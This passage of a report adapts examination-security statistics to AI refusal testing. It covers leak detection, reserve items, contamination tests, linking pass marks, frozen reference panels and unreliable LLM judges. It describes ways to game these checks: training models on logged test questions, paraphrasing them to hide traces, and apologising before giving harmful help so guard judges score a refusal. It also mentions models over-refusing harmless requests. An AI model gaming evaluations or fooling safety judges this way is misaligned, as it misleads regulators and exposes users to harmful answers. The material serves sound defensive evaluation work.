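Here π₀ is the share of wrong answers before the leak, α sets the timing and β sets the speed. A sound item has β = 0. If β is clearly negative, wrong answers are disappearing and the program flags the item.

They tested the method on simulated 40-item exams, with 500 candidates a day and a bank of 400 items used for 30 days. In one scenario, 20 thieves took the exam in the first four days and memorised ten items each. In the other, 20 ordinary candidates shared ten items each at random times in the first 25 days. The simulations also varied how fast the answers spread.

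| Time until half the candidates know a leaked item | Organised theft: leaks caught, average delay | Random sharing: leaks caught, average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 94%, 17.5 days | 68%, 12.4 days |
| 1.4 days | 99%, 3.5 days | 99%, 3.0 days |
| half a day | 99%, 5.0 days | 99.7%, 2.6 days |

At every speed tested, the method wrongly flagged between 2% and 8% of the sound items. It also estimated the date of each leak to within about a day, so an examination body could rescore later candidates without the leaked item. But by the time the method flagged a leaked item, on average between 46% and 100% of new candidates already knew the answer.

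These delays are short because the exam is large. Each item received about 50 answers a day, so a delay of 3.5 days means roughly 175 answers. A refusal item with 27 answers a year would take more than six years to get that many.

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on ten days of data from a real exam with 2,905 items. It flagged 32 items, while Zhang's 2014 procedure flagged more than 600, and nobody knows which items had really leaked. The team takes the low number as a sign that the exam was fairly secure. But at the nominal error rate of 5%, chance alone should have produced about 145 flags, so ten days may have been too short for the method to work properly.

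### Weighing false alarms across the whole bank

A tester with thousands of items cares less about any one of them than about how many leaked items remain in use. Chen, Lee and Li (2020), in *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing*, therefore set the limit for the whole bank. After each sitting, their method works as follows:

1. For every item, calculate W, the probability that the item has already leaked, given all the results so far.
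2. Sort the items from the lowest W to the highest.
3. Keep as many items as possible, starting from the lowest, while the average W of the kept items stays at or below a target such as 1%.
4. Send the rest to experts for review.

Suppose six items have W values of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 1%, 3% and 20%. The first five average 0.94%, so the tester keeps them all, including the one at 3%. Adding the sixth would raise the average to 4.1%, so the tester sends it to review. Among all rules that meet the target using the same information, this one sends the fewest items to review.

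To calculate W, Chen and colleagues assume that each use of an item has a probability ρ of leaking it. They express each result as X, the number of standard errors by which candidates beat the prediction. X averages zero for a sound item and μ for a leaked one. From the item's second use onwards, the program updates a running total, U, and converts it to a probability:

new U = (1 + U) · exp(μX − μ²/2) / (1 − ρ), and W = U/(U + 1/ρ).

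With ρ = 0.05 and μ = 2, W is 0.7% if the result on the second use exactly matches the prediction, and 51% if the result is 2.5 standard errors above it.

In a simulation, each sitting used 50 of 500 items and had between 1,001 and 3,000 candidates, and 5% to 10% of candidates knew each leaked item. The tester knew only the likely ranges of the leak rate and of the share of informed candidates. After each sitting, the median share of leaked items among those kept was under 0.4%, and the method typically sent fewer than seven items to review. Up to about 73% of the reviewed items had not leaked. An examination body can tolerate these false alarms because its experts only have to check a handful of questions.

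The method needs some items that nobody has seen. Chen and colleagues put at least five on every form to estimate how able that day's candidates are, so that a strong group's high scores aren't mistaken for a leak. On a refusal test, reserve items could similarly show whether models in general had become safer.

The assumed leak rate is harder to apply to AI testing. In the simulations, items leaked independently of one another, and each lasted at least ten sittings on average, but a developer's log captures all 300 items at the first sitting. If the regulator sets ρ close to 1 in the formula, W is close to 1 for nearly every used item and the method flags them all for review, which the regulator could have decided from its ledger alone.

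### Why monitoring items works poorly for AI models

The models are few, and they are often related. Several services may run on the same underlying model, and a developer's new version usually resembles its last one, so their answers are not independent. Suppose the 27 answers to an item come from nine families of three models, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family. This correlation raises the variance, as near-paraphrases on a form do. Here the variance doubles, so the 27 answers give only as much information as 13 or 14 independent ones.

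Averaging over developers also hides a change in one developer's model. If models refuse an item 80% of the time and one of 27 developers trains its model to always refuse it, the item's expected refusal rate rises by only 0.7 percentage points. No practical test would detect a rise that small, yet that developer's score on the whole form may have risen by much more.

Finally, as with ceiling effects, a rise in refusals may just mean that models have become safer. Comparing one model's results on two sets of questions avoids these problems, because it needs no other models and real improvement should raise results on both sets.

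### Comparing exposed items with secure ones

*Detecting Candidate Preknowledge of Items Using A Predictive Checking Method* (Wang, 2016) divides an exam into secure items, which hardly anyone has seen, and items that may have leaked. An honest candidate should show about the same ability level, θ, on both.

A likelihood-ratio test measures how much better two separate levels explain the answers than a single level does. Let L be the probability of all the candidate's answers under the best-fitting single level, and L₂ their probability when the secure and exposed items each have their own best-fitting level. The statistic is

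R = √(2(ln L₂ − ln L)),

with a minus sign if the candidate did worse on the exposed items. For an honest candidate, R is approximately standard normal, so a value above 1.645 occurs only about 5% of the time.

Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the full range of plausible levels. Let P₁(θ) be the probability of each level given the answers to the secure items, and P₂(θ) the same for the exposed items. The divergence is

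D = Σ P₁(θ) ln(P₁(θ)/P₂(θ)).

D is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If both are bell curves with standard deviation s and their centres are d apart, D = d²/(2s²). For example, if the centres are 1.0 for the secure items and 2.5 for the exposed ones, and s = 0.5, D is 4.5. D is positive whichever set the candidate did better on, so Wang adds a sign to show the direction, and simulates honest candidates to find the cutoff.

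Wang's own method uses the secure items to predict the range of scores an honest candidate would get on the exposed items, then checks whether the actual score is above nearly all of that range. In simulations, knowing an item raised the chance of a correct answer by 50 percentage points, capped at 100%. With 20 exposed items, all leaked, the method caught about 65% of average candidates with five secure items and 93% with 20. When only 12 of the 20 exposed items had leaked, the figures fell to 25% and 48%. Even with 20 secure items and every exposed item leaked, it caught only about 35% of the strongest candidates, because they would have answered most of the questions correctly anyway. A regulator would have the same difficulty with a model that already refuses nearly everything it should.

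Wang also used the same approach to look for individual leaked items that a candidate had known in advance, but it found fewer than 20% of them, except among the weakest candidates.

Examination bodies often have to guess which items a candidate might have seen. Free software described in R Documentation's *Detect preknowledge* runs several tests for such prior knowledge, but it assumes that the user already knows which items have leaked. A regulator with a ledger knows which items it has sent to each developer. If developers may be sharing items, the regulator can treat every item it has ever used as exposed.

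### A worked refusal example

Suppose that a form contains 300 exposed should-refuse items and 300 reserve items, which no developer has seen. A model refuses 291 of the exposed items (97%) and 264 of the reserve items (88%). If exposure made no difference, the best estimate of its refusal rate would be 555/600, or 92.5%, and the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.925 × 0.075 × (1/300 + 1/300)) = 0.0215.

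The gap of 0.09 is therefore 4.2 standard errors. The likelihood-ratio statistic is almost the same, at 4.3, when θ is replaced with a separate refusal rate for each set. Chance would produce a gap this large in the same direction about once in 70,000 tests.

If the model refuses every item the developer trained it on and 88% of all others, the formula for mixed forms puts the share of exposed items used in training at (0.97 − 0.88)/(1 − 0.88), or 75%.

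A large gap doesn't prove bad intent, because the developer may have trained on questions its model got wrong, as the Chinese standard encourages. But the regulator can disregard the 97% without proving intent. The 88% is the better estimate of how the model treats new questions, and it is below a 95% pass mark.

The same comparison works in the other direction for should-answer items. A model trained on the exposed items will refuse fewer of them than of the reserve items.

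### How many reserve items the comparison needs

Using a reserve item exposes it, so the regulator has a reason to use few of them. The table gives the approximate chance of detecting the same model, with true refusal rates of 97% and 88%, when the form has 300 exposed items and fewer reserve items.

| Reserve items | Chance of detection, 1 in 20 honest developers flagged | Chance of detection, 1 in 1,000 honest developers flagged |
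|---|---|---|
| 300 | over 99% | 90% |
| 150 | 97% | 70% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |
| 50 | 75% | 20% |

With 446 tests a year, a cutoff that flags 1 in 20 honest developers would produce about 22 false positives. That might be acceptable if a flag only leads to a second test with more reserve items. If a flag has serious consequences, the regulator needs the stricter cutoff and therefore a large reserve set.

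A small reserve set also gives a poor estimate of the refusal rate itself. With 50 items, a model that refuses 88% of new questions will usually score between 79% and 97%. The regulator could therefore suspect that the score on the exposed items was too high but still not know whether the model should pass.

A regulator that writes a new test for every test date already gets a score on unseen questions. It can also test the model on several hundred retired questions at almost no cost beyond judging the answers. If both sets are equally hard, a model that does much better on last year's questions than on this month's was probably tuned to the older ones.

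### Matching the two sets

If the reserve items in the example were harder, an honest developer's model could show the same nine-point gap. The comparisons of published and new questions by Young and by Ovalle and colleagues had this weakness.

The safest solution is to write the current and reserve sets together. The regulator could commission 600 items, group near-paraphrases, and randomly assign each group to be used now or held in reserve. Any later difference between the sets then comes from exposure or chance, and the standard error already allows for chance. If the sets are written a year apart, differences can also come from changes in writers, topics and slang.

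Before using its exposed and reserve items, a regulator can also check whether the two sets differ in wording. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, train a simple text classifier to tell seen texts from unseen ones without consulting the language model. In their early comparisons, where the two sets came from different sources, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95, so any difference in the language model's behaviour could have come from the texts themselves. When they split a single source at random, the classifier did no better than chance.

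Two sets of questions can be worded alike and still differ in difficulty, so the regulator should also measure difficulty. It can give both sets to a reference panel, a group of unchanging models that it runs itself. If the panel refuses 90% of the exposed items and 86% of the reserve items, difficulty explains about four points of the nine-point gap. The remaining five points are only about 2.3 standard errors, even if the panel's figures are exact.

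The exposed and reserve sets should be equally hard but not too similar in content. If the reserve items are near-copies of the exposed ones, tuning on the exposed items will probably raise the refusal rate on both sets, and the gap between them will disappear. The comparison also will not reveal a model that behaves better because it recognises the style of the test, since it would do so on both sets.

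### Harmless twins of exposed items

A gap between exposed and reserve items shows that a model treats familiar questions differently, but not what it has learned about them. Should-answer twins, which are harmless requests that keep the conspicuous words of should-refuse items, could help. If an exposed item is a request for a leaflet stirring up hatred against a group in a named town, its twin might be a request for a museum text about how such leaflets once turned the town's residents against that group.

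The regulator would write twins for both exposed and reserve items, then compare how often the model refuses them. Suppose it refuses 25 of 100 twins of exposed items and 8 of 100 twins of reserve items. The gap is 3.2 standard errors, which suggests that the model has learned to refuse the words in the exposed items. If it answers both sets of twins but still does better on the exposed items than on the reserve items, it has probably memorised the exact wording of the exposed items. A model that has learned the difference between the items and their twins should refuse the reserve items and answer both sets of twins.

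The comparison with twins of reserve items is essential because safety training can make a model refuse harmless questions in general, as it did in the study by López-Ávila and colleagues. Without it, a high refusal rate on the twins of exposed items could come from that general tendency.

A developer can defeat the twin test by writing its own harmless twin for each logged question and training the model on the pairs, so that it answers the twins. This may only hide the developer's tuning, or it may improve the model if the training generalises well. Testers could tell which from the refusal rate on reserve items.

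### Looking for the test in the training data

Researchers have also developed contamination tests to try to establish whether a language model trained on a given text. These tests look for traces of the text itself instead of an inflated score.

| Test | What the tester compares | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The probability the model gives to the test items and to similar unseen texts | Probabilities for each word of the item |
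| Item order | The probability of the items in their stored order and in shuffled orders | Probabilities for long sequences of items |
| Marker string | Whether the model can continue a random string that the tester placed among the items | Ordinary replies, or preferably probabilities |
| Prompted recall | Whether the model can complete or recognise an item's exact wording | Ordinary replies |

Training a model on a text raises the probability the model assigns to that text, and likelihood tests rely on this effect. The simplest version flags texts whose average probability is unusually high. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes refinements that focus on the most informative words or compare the text with slightly altered copies. It also cites several studies which found that single training texts are inherently hard to recognise, because models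 are trained on huge collections and usually process each text only once. A developer tuning a model on a few hundred logged questions would probably repeat them, which should leave a stronger trace.

An order test pools evidence from many items. If the model was trained on the items in a particular order, it should assign that order a higher probability than random rearrangements of the same items. Developers normally shuffle their training examples, which removes most of this evidence.

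In refusal training, developers commonly train the model to predict only the reply and not the user's message, so the model can learn to refuse a question without learning to reproduce it. A test that measures the probability the model assigns to a question's text could then miss a question bank that the developer had used extensively in training.

How well a likelihood test works depends on the number of items, the share of them that the model has seen, e, and the difference that exposure makes. Shihab and colleagues express that difference as d, the average shift in the test's measurement divided by its standard deviation on unseen items. With plenty of unseen items for comparison, the number needed for an 80% chance of detection at a 5% false-alarm rate is approximately

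m = (2.49/(e·d))².

With d = 0.5, a tester needs only 25 items if the model has seen all of them, but about 620 if it has seen a fifth of them. With a 300-item form, the tester could reliably detect exposure only if the model had seen at least 29% of the items. Shihab and colleagues found the formula too optimistic. In nine experiments, using the number of items it prescribed gave detection rates between 1% and 74% instead of the intended 80%.

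They also measured d by training a small model (160 million parameters) on reading-comprehension questions, each repeated four times. Training on the exact questions and answers shifted the measurement by about 1.0 standard deviations, on paraphrases by 0.7, and on shuffled words by 0.4. Training on the answers alone left no detectable trace. A developer could therefore weaken the signal by training on paraphrases of the regulator's questions, and would probably still get most of the benefit.

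Contamination tests have been unreliable in practice. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of 25 models by Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert in which the tests gave the right result in only 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. Sometimes a difference between two sets of text was mistaken for evidence of training, and sometimes the tests had too few items to detect anything. A result of "no evidence" therefore counts as evidence that a model hasn't seen the questions only if the tester can show that the test would have detected exposure.

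Outside auditors of commercial models usually have no suitable unseen texts for comparison, but a regulator does if it wrote its exposed and reserve items together and split them at random. The regulator would also need the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide for text that users submit.

Prompted recall needs no special access. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the tester adds an instruction that steers the model towards the text and alters the text to see whether the model remembers the original. The study also examines whether capable models can work out the answer without having memorised it, and whether developers now block the reproduction of memorised text. Refusal tests add a further obstacle, because a model asked to finish the wording of a request for help with a bombing may refuse.

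Marker strings work best in published files, where a random string can sit beside the questions without affecting them. In a live test, the developer receives only the questions, so the marker would have to be part of one. A regulator could give each developer a different invented town in the same question. If a second developer's model later reproduced the town that only the first had seen, the regulator would know that the question had passed between the two developers. Finding no such trace would not rule out a leak, since a developer can replace every name before training.

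## Keeping the pass mark comparable when questions and models change

When a regulator replaces questions, the new version of the test may be harder or easier than the old one, so a refusal rate of 95% may no longer mean the same thing. Questions that stay in use can also become easier or harder over time, which examination bodies call parameter drift. To keep a pass mark comparable, these bodies use linking, a calculation that puts scores from different versions on one scale.

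### How much drift matters

In 1983 the statistician Harvey Goldstein pointed out that if more pupils get a question right than ten years earlier, the results on that question can't show whether the pupils know more or the question has become easier. Results on many questions can at least show which ones became easier or harder relative to the rest. In *Item Pool Maintenance in the Presence of Item Parameter Drift* (1988), Bock, Muraki and Pfeiffenberger studied ten years of results from the College Board's physics test. They found that questions drifted in difficulty according to their subject matter, as American schools changed which parts of physics they emphasised. They found no drift in discrimination, which is how well a question separates stronger students from weaker ones.

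Difficulty, b, and the test taker's level, θ, share a unit, the logit. Rupp and Zumbo (2003), in *Which Model is Best?*, measure the effect of a drift of τ logits as the change in the probability of a response:

Δ = P(θ, b) − P(θ, b + τ).

If an item with a discrimination of 1 becomes half a logit easier, its refusal rate rises from 80% to 87%, or from 95% to 97%. If a tenth of the items on a form drift that far, the overall score rises by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. Rupp and Zumbo conclude that the distortion is minor in most practical circumstances, as Wells, Subkoviak and Serlin had found in 2002.

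Later work mostly agrees. *The Impact of Item Parameter Drift in Computer Adaptive Testing (CAT)* found that drift had negligible effects on pass/fail decisions in simulations, and that its size mattered more than the number of drifting items. In *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift Study*, Wei He (2022) re-estimated the difficulty of about 9,700 items from an American school test at least four years after their first use. Rescoring old tests with the new values changed average scores by at most 0.03 logits, although some pupils' scores moved by up to half a logit.

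A small change in score can still affect whether a model near the pass mark passes. On a 300-item form, raising a model's expected score from 95% to 95.5% increases its chance of passing from 57% to 72%. Leaks can also cause much larger drift than these studies considered. A leak that raises an item's refusal rate from 80% to 95% makes the item 1.6 logits easier, and a developer's log can expose every item on a form at once.

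### Why refusal items drift

Results on a refusal item can change for at least five reasons, and only some of them make the item invalid.

| Cause | What changes | Can the regulator still use the item? |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | Developers who know the item train their models on it | Not for any developer that may know it |
| General progress | Models refuse more should-refuse items of every kind, including new ones | Yes, because the models changed and the item did not |
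| News event | Models start refusing a harmless question, such as one about a bridge that someone has since bombed | Yes, if the model should still answer, but the item is now harder |
| New policy | The regulator changes its mind about what models should refuse | Only with a new scoring rule, and not for comparisons with earlier years |
| New scorer | The same answer gets a different verdict | Yes, after rescoring the old answers |

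A regulator that removed every item whose results changed would throw away valid evidence of progress. It would also lose should-answer items about subjects in the news, which help test whether a model refuses too much.

### Linking two forms through shared questions

If this year's models score lower than last year's, either the models are less safe or the test form is harder. Examination bodies separate these explanations by including some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both forms. *Test Equating of the Medical Licensing Examination in 2003 and 2004* (Yim and Huh, 2006) used 30 common items to link two years of the Korean exam, which had 500 questions in 2003 and 550 in 2004. After linking, the 2004 questions were easier by an average of 0.5 on the common scale, and the 2004 candidates were more able by 0.94. A rise of nearly a standard deviation in one year is large for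 a national exam. If the 2004 candidates had already known some of the common questions, that knowledge would have raised their estimated ability.

The simplest method uses the Rasch model, which is the two-parameter model with the same discrimination for every item. Each time a tester estimates difficulties from a new group of models, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so the tester can set it at the group's average level. If the new group is safer, the anchors look easier relative to that zero, although they haven't changed. The shift is

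B = mean(new difficulty of the anchors) − mean(old difficulty of the anchors).

Subtracting B from a new item's difficulty puts it on last year's scale. For example, if the anchors' average difficulty was −0.4 last year and −0.9 this year, B is −0.5. A new item with a difficulty of 0 on this year's scale has a difficulty of 0.5 on last year's.

The two scales can also differ in spread. The mean–sigma method corrects for this with

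A = SD(old)/SD(new) and K = mean(old) − A · mean(new),

where SD is the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties. A difficulty of b on the new scale becomes A·b + K on the old one, and discriminations are divided by A. When the spreads are equal, A is 1 and K is simply −B. Bilicioglu Gunes and Zeybekoglu Yesil (2026), in *Examining the joint impact of missing data mechanisms and item parameter drift*, prefer the Stocking–Lord method, which picks A and K so that the anchors' expected total score is as similar as possible on both scales at every level of ability. They consider it less sensitive to a few odd anchors than mean–sigma.

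### A 95% pass mark on a harder form

Suppose the old form has 300 should-refuse items, 100 each at difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. The new form has the same mix of difficulties on its own scale, but B is −0.5, so on the old scale its items lie at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. To convert the pass mark, the tester finds the θ at which a model would refuse 95% of the old form, which is 3.23, and calculates what percentage of the new form the same model would refuse.

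| | Old form | New form |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on the 100 easiest items | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| Refusals on the 100 middle items | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Refusals on the 100 hardest items | 90.3% | 84.9% |
| Equivalent pass mark | 95.0% | 92.1% |

The new pass mark is therefore about 276 refusals instead of 285. If the regulator kept the mark at 95%, an unchanged model that had a 57% chance of passing the old form would have about a 3% chance of passing the new one. The same calculation applies to should-answer items on their own scale. If those became harder by the same amount, the 5% ceiling on refusals would rise to about 8%.

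The Chinese standard sets the same percentages for every form, however hard the questions are. Adjusting them for a harder form would be fairer to developers, but the regulator should first find out why the form is harder. If it is harder because users have started making harmful requests in subtler ways, a lower pass mark lets through models that give more harmful answers in real use. Linking only shows which mark on the new form corresponds to the old standard, so the regulator still has to decide whether that standard is strict enough.

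### Finding anchors that have drifted

Linking assumes that the anchors themselves have not drifted. The robust z test looks for anchors that moved differently from the others. If D is an anchor's new difficulty minus its old one,

z = (D − median of all D) / (0.74 × interquartile range of all D).

The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and 0.74 times that range is about one standard deviation for a bell curve. A few extreme values barely change the median or the interquartile range, so one bad anchor can't inflate the measured spread enough to go undetected.

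Suppose nine anchors have changed by −1.4, −0.7, −0.7, −0.7, −0.5, −0.5, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3 logits. The median is −0.5 and the interquartile range is 0.4. The first anchor has a z of −3.0, outside the usual limits of ±1.96, while the others are within ±0.7. Dropping it changes B from −0.6 to −0.5. Keeping it would have lowered the new pass mark in the example from 92.1% to 91.4%. A leaked anchor makes current models look safer than they are, which makes the new questions look harder and lowers the pass mark.

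In simulations by Bilicioglu Gunes and Zeybekoglu Yesil of 40-item forms with eight anchors, drift of up to half a logit in one or two anchors made the linking constants less precise but did not meaningfully bias them. Examination bodies can also repair a drifting item instead of dropping it. *Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations* describes a practice of averaging an item's difficulties after moderate drift in the same direction in two successive banks, and removing the item after large drift. It recommends checking for drift only once several hundred candidates have answered an item.

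When most anchors leak together, the robust z test fails because the median moves with them. *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations* (Stahl and Muckle, 2007) simulated a related error, in which half the items in a test became easier and a standard drift statistic made the unchanged items falsely appear harder. This happened because the statistic forces all the changes to average zero. The share of flagged items is also a poor measure of total drift. Wei He's study flagged between 4.2% and 6.9% of items, but when the changes follow a bell-shaped distribution, the method flags about 5% however large they are.

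If the anchor items leak to only one developer, that developer can get an inflated θ while the overall difficulties look normal. *Potential Impact of Item Parameter Drift Due to Practice and Curriculum Change* found little short-term effect on estimated difficulties when only some test takers had seen the items. *Psychometric Consequences of Subpopulation Item Parameter Drift* found that when anchors drift for only one group, the correct linking constants differ between groups.

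Refusal tests also have few test takers, whereas Wei He had an average of about 206,000 answers per item. If 50 models take each form and refuse an anchor 80% of the time, the standard error of that anchor's change in difficulty is about 0.5 logits. A common rule of thumb is to flag any anchor whose difficulty appears to change by more than 0.3 logits. Here, that would flag more than half of the anchors whose difficulty had not actually changed.

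### Anchors that stay secret for only one form

Every anchor has to appear at least twice, so a regulator that uses each question only once has no anchors. If developers can log and share the questions, they will know every anchor by the time the second form is used. Suppose this makes every anchor look an extra 0.9 logits easier. The robust z test flags none of them, B becomes −1.4 and the new pass mark falls from 92% to 83%. A model that would have refused only 89% of the old form would then reach the mark on average on new questions.

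A tester can limit this by changing the anchors in stages. Set 1 appears in the January and February forms, set 2 in February and March, and so on. Each anchor appears in only two forms, and no developer knows which items are the anchors. *Evaluating Different Equating Setups in the Continuous Item Pool Calibration* simulated a bank in which common items flagged for drift were dropped in each testing cycle and the others were used for linking. Enough anchors remained in every cycle, with a median of 14 to 15, but the simulation included no real drift.

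Staged anchors work well for human candidates, but a developer can train its model on every question it logs without knowing which ones are anchors. A ledger doesn't help if developers share questions, so the plan is sound only if the regulator can stop them from recording any questions.

Random errors also build up along the chain. With 30 anchors, each given to 50 independent models that refuse it 80% of the time, B has a standard error of about 0.09 logits. After 12 monthly links the standard error is about 0.32, and an error of that size would move the pass mark in the example by more than two percentage points. An occasional direct link between distant forms would limit this error, but its anchors would have to stay secret for much longer.

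### A reference panel of frozen models

A tester can give the same AI models every form of the test without their learning anything from it, which would be impossible with people. It can keep a panel of several dozen open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights (the numbers learned in training), run them on its own machines and never train them again. Answering a question doesn't change a model's weights, so any change in the panel's results must come from the questions or the testing set-up.

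The tester would use this reference panel as follows:

1. Choose models that range from permissive to strict, and store their weights, software and settings.
2. Run them on the first form and estimate each model's θ.
3. Before each test date, run the same models on the new form. Their θ values are already known, so the share that refuse each new item gives its difficulty on the old scale.
4. Convert the pass mark as in the example above.

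The panel makes anchors unnecessary, so each form can use only new questions. These stay on the tester's machines until the test date. Fifty models taking a 300-question form produce 15,000 answers, which software can judge every month but people could not easily. The tester must also freeze the computing set-up, because how a machine runs a model can affect its replies even when the weights stay the same. Rerunning a few old questions each month would reveal such changes.

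Researchers have already applied item response theory to language models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses the theory's two-parameter model instead of plain accuracy to estimate language models' abilities. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted it to results from 192 language models on eight safety tests. They point out that the resulting scale lets them compare language models that answered different items. A panel could make comparisons in the same way.

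Even 192 models are few by the standards of examinations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and estimated the item parameters separately in each. The 25 items in *AdvBench* with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised the figure to 68%, and a panel of 50 models would need such assumptions too. The Rasch model avoids estimating discriminations by assuming that all items discriminate equally well, but that assumption did not hold for any of the eight tests.

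### When the panel is a poor guide

A panel can't measure the difficulty of items that nearly all of its models fail. Suppose its 50 models all have θ = 0. On average, about 1.5 of them will refuse an item with a difficulty of 3.5, and about 0.5 will refuse one with a difficulty of 4.5. The panel can hardly distinguish the two items, but a strong current model at θ = 4 would refuse the easier one 62% of the time and the harder one 38%. Ceiling effects are also a problem, and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes them as substantial in safety tests.

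Weak models may also fail for different reasons than strong ones. A small model might help with a disguised request because it doesn't detect the disguise, while a strong one detects it but complies because of the excuse. The same item could then become easier for strong models and stay hard for the panel.

More generally, the two-parameter model assumes that an AI model with a higher θ is more likely to succeed on every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes an alternative in which particular models can do unusually well or badly on particular items. Refusal tests seem to need something like this. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single tendency to refuse explains how 81 models responded to *HarmBench*. Separate scales for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario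 and requests for copyrighted text predicted held-out results much better than any single scale. A quarter of the items concern copyright, which may account for part of the difference, since a model that refuses to help with bombs may still reproduce song lyrics.

Stewart and colleagues also found a few items on which models from different developers behaved differently even when their overall level of refusal was the same. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched models on the same kind of item. A tester should therefore link each broad kind of item separately and include models from several developers. For the Chinese test, a panel of American models could be useless on political questions that their developers never trained them to refuse.

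Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that did better on *HarmBench* and *SORRY-Bench* tended to do worse on a test of harmless requests (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77), which confirms that should-answer items need their own scale. Test forms in several languages pose a similar problem. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) links language versions by using as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages. This should exclude the least consistent items, but it can't reveal a change that affects all the anchors equally.

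The tester can check the panel after each test date by comparing the items that were hard for the panel's models with the items current models failed. If the two lists have little in common, the panel needs newer members. Old and new members should then take the same unseen form, so that the tester can put the new ones on the old scale. The form must be unseen because a new open-weight model may have been trained on questions that the regulator published before the model's release.

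### The scorer is part of the test

A refusal rate depends on what the scorer counts as a refusal. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* notes that human raters often become stricter or more lenient between test dates, which testers call rater drift. If the new form's scorer is stricter than the old form's, the new questions look harder than they are.

Many tests now use a language model as the judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge answers to 141 prompts from AILuminate. He varied the judges' instructions and the randomness of their output, and repeated each combination eight times, for a total of 50,760 verdicts. Disagreement between judges over particular answers accounted for 43.9% of the variance in the verdicts. The wording of the instructions and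 the randomness setting each accounted for less than 5%.

MLCommons quotes a range of 44% to 61%. The upper figure comes from a smaller analysis with three leading commercial models as judges. In the same analysis, the share was only 23.8% for the original three judges and 28.3% for three open-weight judges, so the range depends heavily on the judges and the sample. These figures are shares of the variation between individual verdicts and do not mean that half of a model's refusal rate is noise. The judges disagreed on only about 6% of answers, but on a 300-item form that is 18 answers, and the Chinese pass mark allows only 15 failures.

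High agreement between judges can also be misleading. If two judges each labelled 94% of answers as refusals at random, they would agree 89% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore warns against relying on raw agreement. It found that judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but often disagreed with one another.

Even one judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) tested the scoring tool of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which left the judge's randomness at the provider's default setting. On borderline answers, up to about half of the verdicts differed over 20 identical runs. With the randomness set to zero, one or two of seven borderline answers still changed. Some newer commercial models don't let users control this setting.

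### Judges that mistake an apology for a refusal

Judges can also learn shortcuts. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" into harmful answers without removing anything. They tested nine guard models, which people often use as automated judges. On 282 harmful answers, putting one of three refusal phrases at the start made WildGuard change its verdict from harmful to harmless in 37.7% of cases. Unrelated or neutral sentences did so in only 0.7%. In 51.5% of cases, at least one of the phrases made WildGuard relabel a harmful answer as a refusal, which is even more relevant to a refusal test.

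The training data probably explains this. WildGuard's training set contained 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless, so the guard could learn that an apology makes a response safe. Two guards trained on a set with more varied safe answers changed their verdicts in only about 5% of cases. Feng and colleagues reduced the average rate for seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4% by suppressing a small number of internal components.

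A developer could exploit the shortcut on purpose by training its model to apologise before helping. A model could also pick up this habit by accident, if refusal training teaches it the opening words of a refusal better than it teaches it to withhold the answer. In either case, the measured refusal rate would rise while users still got the harmful answer.

### Rescoring stored answers with one judge

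The regulator should keep every question, full answer and scoring rule, so that when it adopts a new judge it can rescore the old answers and separate the effect of the new judge from a change in the models. Suppose a model scored 95% last year under the old judge, and its successor scores 92% on an equally hard form under the new one. If the new judge gives last year's answers 91%, the change of judge lowered the score by four points, and the successor did one point better than the old model.

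The judge should be an open-weight model on the regulator's own machines, because a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts. Three fixed judges would be better than one. In Messing's analysis, committing to a single judge raised the variance by 55%, while using three judges and three versions of the instructions roughly halved the standard error at nine times the cost. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the judges share.

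A fixed judge can still become less accurate as models change the way they write. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which used 6,642 labels checked by people, warns that the usual ways of validating judges overlook such differences in style. Let s be the share of real refusals that the judge recognises and f the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as refusals. If the measured refusal rate is M, the true rate is

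R = (M − f)/(s − f).

Suppose s = 1 and the true rate is 94%. If f rises from 1/3 to 2/3 because newer models apologise more often before helping, the measured rate rises from 96% to 98%, even though the judge and the share of real refusals haven't changed.

People therefore need to check the judge's verdicts on new models. Random sampling is inefficient, because 100 answers from a model that refuses 94% of requests include only about six non-refusals. MLCommons plans to send answers that its automated judge can't settle to qualified human reviewers, and to track how much of its prompt set they have checked. That would help with low-confidence verdicts, but a verdict may be wrong and still have high confidence when an apology misleads the judge. Reviewers should also read the unusually long answers that the judge counted as refusals, since plain refusals are short.

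## Keeping questions hidden while a model is tested

Many of the examination bodies' methods fail for AI models because developers can keep every question they receive. These methods would work if a tester could question a model without its developer seeing the questions.

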